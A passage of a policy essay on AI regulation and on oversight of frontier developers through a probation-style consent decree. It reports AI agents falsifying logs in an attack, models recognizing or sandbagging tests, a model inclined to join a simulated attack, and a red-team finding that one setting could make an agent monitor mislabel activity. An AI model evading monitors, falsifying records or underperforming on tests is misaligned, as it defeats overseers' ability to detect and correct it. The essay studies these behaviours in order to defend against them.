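An IVO's report must list any weaknesses and recommend corrective actions. The developer then has 14 days to describe in writing what it has done or plans to do, and the IVO has seven more days to give its opinion on whether that is enough. The developer must report to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original assessment. These deadlines are much shorter than TD Bank's.

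However, the FRONTIER Act does not clearly require a developer to follow the verifier's recommendations. It penalizes a very large developer for failing to hire a verifier, denying the verifier access, missing a report or misrepresenting something important, but it sets no penalty for a bad assessment. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might close this gap. Until then, a developer that answers every report truthfully and on time could apparently reject the verifier's advice without breaking any rule in this part of the bill. TD Bank, by contrast, can be in breach of its plea agreement solely because its monitor will not certify its programme.

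The bill puts more direct pressure on the verifier. The Under Secretary's rules must require that an IVO lose its licence if models it verified fail to meet the safety standard. The IVO can keep its licence if it shows that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer's failure to act was to blame. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems in writing. It also gives them a reason to recommend every precaution they can think of, in case one later proves necessary. A developer may find it hard to tell which recommendations on a long list matter.

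A verifier that loses its licence can no longer do this work for anyone, but the developer only has to find another verifier. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill protects licensed verifiers from liability for catastrophic harm unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Injured people would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard. Unlike Weil's insurers, a verifier that misjudged a developer would rarely have to pay for the damage.

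### Would a breach bring stricter review?

The bill's closest provision to stricter review is the Under Secretary's power to order extra assessments. The Under Secretary can require a very large developer to obtain one at any time, to check an earlier assessment, to see whether the developer has carried out corrective actions, or to monitor a change in risk. This explicitly includes changes after a critical safety incident, such as losing control of a model. After the Hugging Face attack, the Under Secretary could have ordered a verifier to check whether OpenAI's new safeguards worked, which METR's first review had left out.

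That would have been useful, but it would not have put OpenAI on probation. The government can use this power without a violation, and a violation does not trigger it. The FRONTIER Act sets no period of closer supervision and no criteria for ending it, and it does not say who would choose the verifier for an extra assessment. If the government chose a second verifier to repeat the first one's tests, the process would be similar to the rechecks that kept auditors honest in Gujarat. A developer allowed to choose could use the verifier that had missed the problem.

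The bill also lets each verifier decide how often to report, as long as it reports at least every six months and follows the Under Secretary's rules. Those rules could perhaps require monthly reports on a developer that had broken the law. That would be up to the Under Secretary, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints without a Senate vote.

The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who has joined the scheme, can sue for up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues, or up to $365 million for one violation that lasts a year. They can also ask for an injunction to ensure compliance. A judge might include outside supervision in the injunction, or the two sides could agree on a monitor in a settlement. The bill mentions neither, so the attorneys general would have to rely on a court's general powers, much as the SEC does when it requires monitors.

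The government would need to know what had happened before going to court, but the bill gives it few ways to find out. The Under Secretary has no subpoena power and no right to inspect a developer's offices or interview its staff. An incident report only has to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether the developer was using the model internally, though later rules could require more. The Under Secretary can obtain an IVO's reports and supporting material, and can use an extra assessment to gather facts indirectly, but only for the very large developers, because the others have no IVO. A smaller frontier developer could submit a minimal report and never face a demand for records like the one that exposed ZTE.

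Registration resembles a conditional licence in that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing an annual disclosure statement and paying a fee. But the bill does not let the Under Secretary refuse a filing because of a company's safety record. The penalty for operating without filing is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, about what a large developer might spend on a few employees.

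### Emergency orders

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or use inside the company. The Secretary could do this only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", whether or not the developer has broken any rules. The order would also cover modified copies of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid it by retraining the model slightly and renaming it.

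The Secretary first issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. This order lasts no more than 45 days. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a new finding. A developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to 10 years.

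This procedure differs sharply from the one the government used against Anthropic in June 2026.

| | Restriction on Anthropic's models | Section 8 order |
|---|---|---|
| Written evidence | None, according to Anthropic | At a hearing, the developer gets all the information the Secretary relied on |
| Burden of proof | Anthropic had to persuade the Commerce Department | The Secretary must show adequate evidence |
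| Length | No fixed end; lasted 18 days | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| Conditions for lifting it | None stated | The order must state them, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them |
| Access to the courts | A customer sued, but the government lifted the controls before a ruling | No review of a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds |

In its commentary on the June draft, the Institute for Law & AI calls the executive branch's reliance on legally questionable powers a serious problem. It says these powers were not designed for frontier AI and give the affected company no due process. The bill fixes much of this, but its protections are slow. A restriction as short as Anthropic's could end before the Secretary reached a decision in the hearing, and no court could review it unless the company raised a constitutional claim.

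The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could try to get around this by giving another reason for a restriction. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited emerging technology and foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could argue that a similar letter had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

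Section 8 could produce something like a conditional licence, because an order can restrict a model until the developer adds specified safeguards, and the Secretary could require a verifier's approval before lifting it. But the Secretary must lift the order as soon as the model no longer presents an imminent catastrophic risk, so the government could not use it to supervise the developer after that point, when a monitor would normally begin to look for the cause.

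### The fight over state laws

In return for these federal rules, states could no longer impose new requirements on AI developers for disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting related to catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill's override covers fewer subjects but has no end date.

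The bill's override of state laws would take effect immediately, but large developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks and hire their first auditors. States might therefore have to stop enforcing their laws months before the federal duties began. If a court struck down the federal disclosure rules, for example because they compelled speech, the bill would not automatically restore the states' powers.

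The bill preserves general laws that do not target AI developers, so California could probably continue its suit against OpenAI. It is less clear whether a state judge could order the company to accept an outside reviewer. OpenAI could argue that such an order is a new auditing obligation, which the bill forbids states to impose. California could answer that the judge is only enforcing a general law. If OpenAI won, states could not impose a monitor for catastrophic risks, and the bill does not provide for a federal one.

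Supporters think uniform rules are worth this drawback. Obernolte said that the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and in a summary, the sponsors warned of a patchwork of state regulations. Fathom, which promotes IVOs, called the bill the most complete federal framework yet for outside verification of frontier AI. OpenAI had wanted much lighter oversight in March 2025, when it asked the White House to shield companies from state AI laws and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government.

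The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also wants a federal law. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill's override and its lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The bill accepts reports of critical safety incidents from the public, so an employee could file one, but would have no new federal protection against being fired for it. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and those protections might survive the override because they do not concern disclosure by the developer itself. The lack of whistleblower provisions is a serious weakness because the bill gives the government no investigators, and insiders may be the only people who know that a developer's report is false.

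The bill had not become law by early December 2026. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models after the Hugging Face attack. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by September 17. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service, so the details may change. Any bill the current Congress has not passed when it ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress and could reintroduce the bill with a narrower override or stronger enforcement, but President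 Trump would still have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto.

### The White House accord

While Congress was still considering mandatory audits, six companies promised the White House voluntary ones. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

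The accord's main advantage is speed. The companies had about three months to hire auditors. The FRONTIER Act would allow a year after it became law, and Illinois will not require audits until 2028. The accord also covers companies in several states without waiting for Congress to settle the dispute over state laws.

But the commitments are voluntary, and the accord sets no penalty for missing the deadline or ignoring an auditor. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor may therefore have to start with standards that the company wrote, as PwC did at Facebook.

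If a company broke its promise and told the public that an auditor was checking its work when none was, a state or the FTC could still sue it for deception. The government also showed in June that it could take a model offline by sending a letter, so companies have reason to stay on good terms with it. That pressure can lead a company to hire an auditor, but it is a poor way to make the company act on the auditor's findings, because officials can apply it unevenly and the company cannot know in advance what will satisfy them.

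A company could hire auditors under the accord and then ignore their warnings, as Ranbaxy did with its early consultants. The auditors could be more effective if they had to send their findings to the government as well as the company, and if the January standards required companies to fix serious problems by a set date.

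## Fitting these sanctions to a frontier AI developer

American laws and bills mostly fine a developer that breaks the rules and leave closer supervision to a court or a settlement. The eight clauses below are a template for such a settlement. They apply to an invented developer, Larch, whose safety framework promises six weeks of tests before anyone uses a new model. Larch released a model without doing the tests and told the state's attorney general that it had done them. To avoid a trial, it accepts two years of probation under a consent decree. No American regulator licenses AI models, so the power to hold back Larch's next model has to come from the decree.

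### Why Larch skipped the tests

Larch's next model would earn $20 billion a year. If Larch skips the six weeks of safety work and releases the model early, it gains about $2.3 billion. A $1 million fine, the most that California's SB 53 allows for one violation, would cost it 26 minutes of the model's revenue.

A three-month ban on the model would cost Larch $5 billion. If Larch cares only about money, the ban deters it when $5 billion multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds $2.3 billion, which requires a chance of detection above 46%. This threshold is six weeks divided by the thirteen weeks of the ban, so it does not depend on how much the model earns. A ban shorter than six weeks therefore could not deter Larch, even if reviewers caught every breach.

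Suppose an outside review catches 30% of breaches. With one review, the expected cost of the ban is only $1.5 billion, so skipping the tests is still profitable. Two independent reviews would both miss a breach 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so together they would catch 51%, which is just enough to make skipping the tests unprofitable.

| Supervision | Chance that Larch expects to serve the ban | Expected cost | Result of skipping the tests |
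|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 30% | $1.5 billion | Gains $0.8 billion |
| Two independent reviews | 51% | $2.55 billion | Loses $0.2 billion |
| Two reviews, but the second catches only 10% of what the first missed | 37% | $1.85 billion | Gains $0.5 billion |
| Two independent reviews, but Larch sees only an 80% chance that the state will enforce the ban | 41% | $2.04 billion | Gains $0.3 billion |

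Reviewers who read the same logs, run the same tests or use the same AI model to search the records will tend to miss the same breaches. If the second reviewer catches fewer than about 23% of the breaches the first missed, the ban no longer deters Larch. If it catches none of them, Larch has paid for a second review that doesn't make it any more likely to be caught.

To be deterred, Larch must also think the ban is more than 90% likely to be enforced, even with two independent reviews. ZTE's seven-year ban lasted 89 days, so Larch could reasonably expect its customers and political allies to rescue it. If Larch thought enforcement was only as likely as not, the ban would have to last about 24 weeks to deter it, and a longer ban is even less credible. Improving detection is therefore a safer way to strengthen the threat than lengthening the ban.

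The 30% is an assumption, since nobody has measured how many breaches a reviewer of an AI developer catches. The sums leave out lawsuits and lost customers, which would make getting caught more expensive. But they also count every week of sales as equally valuable, although the first weeks are probably worth the most because rivals have not yet caught up. Higher early sales make skipping the tests more tempting and a later ban less expensive. Because the margin is so thin, Larch's order should combine the ban with measures that make it hard for Larch to release a model without doing the tests.

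### What the order covers

> 1. This order binds Larch and every company it controls for two years from the day both reviewers start work. It covers every model that Larch trains, uses or sells. Larch breaks the order if it skips a required test, withholds or falsifies a record, or uses or releases a model before clause 5 allows it. A bad test result that Larch reports on time is not a breach.

An order covering one model would soon be out of date. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) notes that developers change their models almost weekly and proposes regulating the company instead. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) develops the same idea and suggests an illustrative threshold that would cover any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

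Some dangers do not come from any single model. A spy might steal a research secret, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. A capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons could become dangerous when combined with a weaker model that knows about them. An AI service is also more like a bank than a drug maker, because its safety depends on what the developer does every day. Once a drug is on the market, a change inside the company rarely makes it more dangerous, whereas a failure in a bank's controls can make a safe product risky overnight.

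Ball and Ramakrishnan were writing about permanent rules, which have to define who they cover. Probation doesn't need such a definition because it applies to a company that has already committed a violation.

The last sentence of the clause addresses another of their concerns. If a dangerous ability in its model brings a developer under regulation, the developer has a reason not to look for one. Larch should be able to find that its model is good at breaking into computers, report it, and face nothing worse than a delay.

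### Who reviews Larch

> 2. The state chooses two reviewers from unconnected organizations. Each reviews every new model separately and files its findings before seeing the other's. The state sets their fees, and Larch pays them into an account that the court controls. For a year afterwards, the reviewers' staff may not work for Larch or its rivals.

The rules on how reviewers are chosen and paid follow the Gujarat experiment, in which engineers also rechecked a fifth of the auditors' readings. Rechecking on that scale can keep a reviewer honest but finds few new breaches. If Larch's second reviewer examined only a fifth of what the first reviewer examined, the chance of detecting a breach would rise from 30% to about 34%. The order therefore requires two full reviews.

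*Frontier AI Auditing* roughly estimates that the most intensive audits would cost several million dollars a year, which Larch would earn from its new model in a few hours. Finding reviewers who are both qualified and independent is much harder than paying them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of firm that might check whether a developer follows its framework. It rated the Big Four accounting firms high for experience with compliance reviews and for handling sensitive information, but low for AI expertise. Specialists in testing AI models, such as METR, had the expertise but no experience of compliance reviews.

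Homewood and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by having an accounting firm lead the review and hire an evaluation firm for the technical work. This is sensible, although they also rate the Big Four accounting firms highly for reputation, and PwC, one of the four, gave Facebook favorable assessments despite its reputation. For Larch, the state could appoint one team of that kind and build the other around a computer security firm and university researchers, since teams with different backgrounds are less likely to make the same mistakes.

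Many of the people best qualified to audit a frontier developer have worked for one or own shares in one. *Frontier AI Auditing* would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. It would let recent employees of developers do narrow technical jobs under someone else's direction. It also proposes training academics, who have many of the necessary skills. These measures could probably staff two teams for one offender but could not quickly do so for every large developer, so the state should reserve this arrangement for companies that have broken the rules.

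### Access without leaks

> 3. The reviewers work in Larch's offices, on computers Larch supplies, with the same access as Larch's own safety researchers. They may speak to any employee without a manager present. If Larch refuses a request, it must give the state a written reason within two working days. If the reason is inadequate, the reviewers may assume that what Larch withheld would have counted against it.

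*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends placing outside reviewers with this kind of access inside developers. In a trial at Anthropic in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past the company's system for monitoring its agents. Changing a single setting made the system mislabel an agent's activity, so that monitors would probably miss it. METR thought the flaw would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host such reviewers, which Larch would be required to do.

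A reviewer could leak something or give thieves a way in. Someone who stole a copy of Larch's model could run it without its safeguards. Other industries share this concern, and Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by outside parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Having reviewers work on site reduces the risk because Larch never has to send its secrets over the internet. Larch can also vet the reviewers, stop them from taking copies home, and keep a record of the files they open.

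That record could show Larch what the reviewers are about to test. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for test environments that the company cannot watch, while Charnock and colleagues suggest that the company monitor reviewers for misuse of their access. Larch could do both if a small security team kept the record of files and had no contact with the people who train the models. Even that team would not be able to see the reviewers' test questions.

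Employees may also withhold information from reviewers. Homewood and colleagues list fear of retaliation, confidentiality agreements and worry about the company's legal liability as reasons. Many Larch employees probably also own shares, which a bad finding could make less valuable. Private interviews help with the fear of retaliation, and the decree can expressly release employees from confidentiality agreements when they talk to the reviewers, but it can do little about their financial interest in a good finding.

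The rule on refusals comes from financial auditing, where an auditor who cannot get the evidence must qualify the opinion or decline to give one. Without such a rule, Larch could withhold its worst records and argue later that nobody had proved anything.

### Logs and internal use

> 4. Larch logs every training run and everything its agents do, in a system the agents cannot alter. Each month Larch accounts for all the computing power it used. It tells the reviewers within one day if an agent evades a restriction, a safeguard fails or someone gives agents wider permissions.

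Models change much faster than monitors usually report. TD Bank's monitor may take nine months to produce a first report, by which time Larch might have replaced the model in question. Charnock and colleagues therefore want permanent reviewers, much as nuclear regulators station at least two inspectors at every American plant. A reviewer who is already there can act quickly. During the trial at Anthropic, METR found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, and the company fixed it in less than a day.

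Reviewers who stay at a company also learn what is normal there. In ARI's fictional account of a developer called Unicorn AI, government examiners work inside the company all year. Their leader would notice if a test that used to take six weeks took only two, and would ask why, which is how somebody might have caught Larch.

A deeper review can find more. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance and, in January 2026, gave rough estimates of when each would be possible.

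| Level | Length and estimated cost | What it could still miss | When possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between a company's documents and what it does | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Secret training runs and long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
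| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors at that level assume the company is not actively deceiving them, which nobody should assume about Larch. A full third-level audit may not yet be possible, but the order can borrow the reviewers' permanent presence and the monthly account of computing power from that level. If Larch's chips did far more work than its known projects can explain, the reviewers would ask what the rest was for. The reviewers could still miss a small secret project.

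They would also examine models that Larch doesn't sell. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors can give a clean report on a company's best-known product and miss a riskier research model with wider permissions. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model. Some of the agents also falsified their records, so Larch's agents must not be able to alter the logs.

### Before each release

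> 5. Larch gives both reviewers each new model, with a written argument that the model is safe enough, at least 45 days before anyone except Larch's testers uses it. The reviewers test it for 30 days while Larch does its own tests. If either reviewer objects, Larch has seven days to answer and the state has seven more to decide. Larch may go ahead on day 45 if it has finished its tests and no objection stands. The clock stops while Larch owes the reviewers access or records. Larch may not publish a model for download unless both reviewers agree in writing.

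The timetable adapts the one in ARI's scenario. ARI warns that "a gate without a timetable is an indefinite hold", and Larch could fairly complain if two overcautious reviewers could delay a $20 billion product for as long as they liked. An extra 45 days would cost Larch about $2.5 billion. But the reviewers work during the six weeks of tests that Larch's own framework already requires, so the order adds only three days.

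Larch's rivals may still gain an advantage by testing for less time. Part of that gain only offsets the head start Larch got by skipping its tests. But customers might move to a less careful developer, which would leave the public no safer. A probation order that binds only Larch cannot prevent that. The remedy is routine testing rules for every large developer, with the stricter review added for offenders.

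Clause 5 restricts downloads because a suspended ban on a model is worthless once thousands of people have their own copy of it.

### What counts as safe enough

*Frontier AI Auditing* finds no criteria for auditing frontier AI that are both universally accepted and sufficiently detailed. Developers' own frameworks are a poor substitute, and few of them provide for serious outside review. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers on their commitments to such review. Anthropic got 75%, but it had limited its reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". OpenAI got 50%, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI got 10% each.

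The reviewers can start by making Larch's promises specific enough to check. Homewood and colleagues suggest breaking each promise into an objective and a list of controls, which a reviewer can mark as done or not done. If a developer promises that its safety assessment will stay accurate after release, the controls might include naming two people to watch over it and reviewing the main threats every quarter. The reviewers then test a random selection of the controls. PwC checked Facebook against controls that Facebook had written, so the state should have to approve Larch's list.

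A list of controls shows whether Larch keeps its promises, but not whether the promises are good enough. For that, the clause requires what engineers call a safety case, a written argument common in aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The reader starts by assuming the system is unsafe. This suits probation well because it puts the burden of proof on Larch without requiring the state to write a complete technical standard first.

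An argument still needs a goal. Buhl and colleagues' sketch defines unacceptable risk as at least a one in ten million chance per year that the system causes an event killing 1,000 or more people. Nobody can measure such a small chance for an AI model, so the developer in the sketch argues instead that its model cannot do certain dangerous things at all, such as giving serious help with a weapon. This will be harder to argue as models improve, and Larch would then have to show that its safeguards work. Critics say safety cases can give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little hard evidence that they work. But if an argument is weak, having it in writing at least lets two hostile readers criticize it.

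Safety cases also help with constant updates. Larch cannot wait 45 days for every weekly change, so each safety case should state how much the model can change before the case expires. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets one limit at further training that uses more than 10% of the original training's computing power. Larch's limits should also cover changes outside the model, such as connecting it to a new tool or relaxing a filter. Changes within these limits could go ahead after automatic tests, and the reviewers would examine a sample later. The limits must apply to the running total of changes, or Larch could avoid them by dividing a large change into small ones.

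### Models that recognize tests

A model may behave better when it thinks someone is testing it, whereas a factory's wastewater doesn't get cleaner when an inspector measures it. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the share of cases where the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to more than 20% during one stage of training. Other researchers have shown that models can deliberately do badly on a test to hide a dangerous ability. Tests can also fail for other reasons. Anthropic's automatic tests found no severe problem in a model called Hacker-Opus, even though it was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

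To make tests harder to recognize or prepare for, the reviewers should write their own and keep them secret from Larch. They can hide a unique marker in the test material, which would later reveal whether Larch had trained a model on it. They can also test versions of the model saved during training, because a bad habit may appear partway through and then become hard to detect. For the same reason, Charnock and colleagues suggest inspecting a random sample of the model's training tasks to see whether any rewarded cheating.

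Records of real work are probably the best check. If Larch's agents behave well in tests but disable safeguards in their daily work, the reviewers should give more weight to the records of that work. None of these checks proves that a model is safe. A failed test is good evidence of a problem, but passing is much weaker evidence of safety, so the order keeps the reviewers in place after the release.

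### The suspended ban

> 6. If the court finds that Larch used or released a model without a required test, or lied about the results, Larch must stop using and selling that model for at least three months, and until both reviewers confirm that Larch has done the missing work. The court hears the case within 14 days. For lesser breaches, such as a late record, the state may take $10 million a day from a $500 million deposit.

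Unlike ZTE, Larch knows in advance what will end its ban. The deposit, like ZTE's escrow account, lets the state punish a small breach without imposing the ban. Without the deposit, the state would probably leave small breaches unpunished.

The ban applies only to the new model, and customers can go back to the previous one. They would notice the loss more than Wells Fargo's customers noticed its growth cap, but hospitals and businesses could keep working. This should make the ban easier to enforce, and so make Larch more likely to believe it will be enforced. Going back is harder for customers who have already rebuilt their systems around the new model, which is another reason to hold a hearing within 14 days. If the hearings took a year, Larch would earn $20 billion in the meantime, four times what the ban would cost it.

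### The public summary

> 7. Every three months the reviewers publish what they examined, what they found, what they could not check and what Larch has not fixed. Larch may remove trade secrets, personal data and details that would help an attacker, but may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. The reviewers state whether any removal affects their conclusions. The state receives the full report at the same time as Larch.

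This follows what Charnock and colleagues recommend for voluntary reviews. They mention that a developer might want an exit clause that would let it block publication as long as it disclosed that the review took place. That may be a reasonable concession to get a volunteer to take part, but there is no reason to offer it to a company on probation. Homewood and colleagues would have even the most ambitious developers publish only a summary and show fuller results privately to governments and large customers. Larch's customers need more than that, because the company has already misled the public authority that was supposed to protect them.

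Publication also makes the ban more believable. If everyone can read that Larch skipped a test, the state cannot quietly decide to overlook it.

Some details should remain private. A list of ways to get past Larch's monitors would help criminals. It could also end up in future models' training data and teach them how to avoid monitoring. The reviewers can report that they found four ways past the monitors and that Larch has closed three, without explaining how any worked.

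### How Larch gets out

> 8. Probation ends after two years if, during the last twelve months, Larch completed every required test on at least two new models, fixed every serious problem by the agreed date, and itself found most of the serious problems that the reviewers found. If not, the court may extend probation by up to one year. The state may order one unannounced review in the year after probation ends.

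The criteria for releasing Larch from probation concern what it does each time it builds a model. Two years without an accident would not be enough, because Larch might only have been lucky. A certificate that its latest model is safe would not be enough either, because Larch will soon replace that model. The criteria require two new models so that Larch cannot pass by releasing nothing until the reviewers have gone.

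Comparing Larch's findings with the reviewers' would test whether Larch could do the job alone, much as the FAA compared Boeing's checks with its own. Larch's staff and the reviewers would test the same model separately and seal their results before comparing them. With only two or three models, there would be few serious problems to count, so the court would have to use some judgment. If both sides found nothing, the reviewers could plant a few known faults in a copy of the model and see whether Larch's staff found them.

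The unannounced review is there because companies have tended to return to their old practices after their monitor left. It gives Larch a reason to keep its testing staff for at least another year. The reviewer would need the same access as in the earlier reviews, so the court should keep the decree's access terms in force until the year is over.
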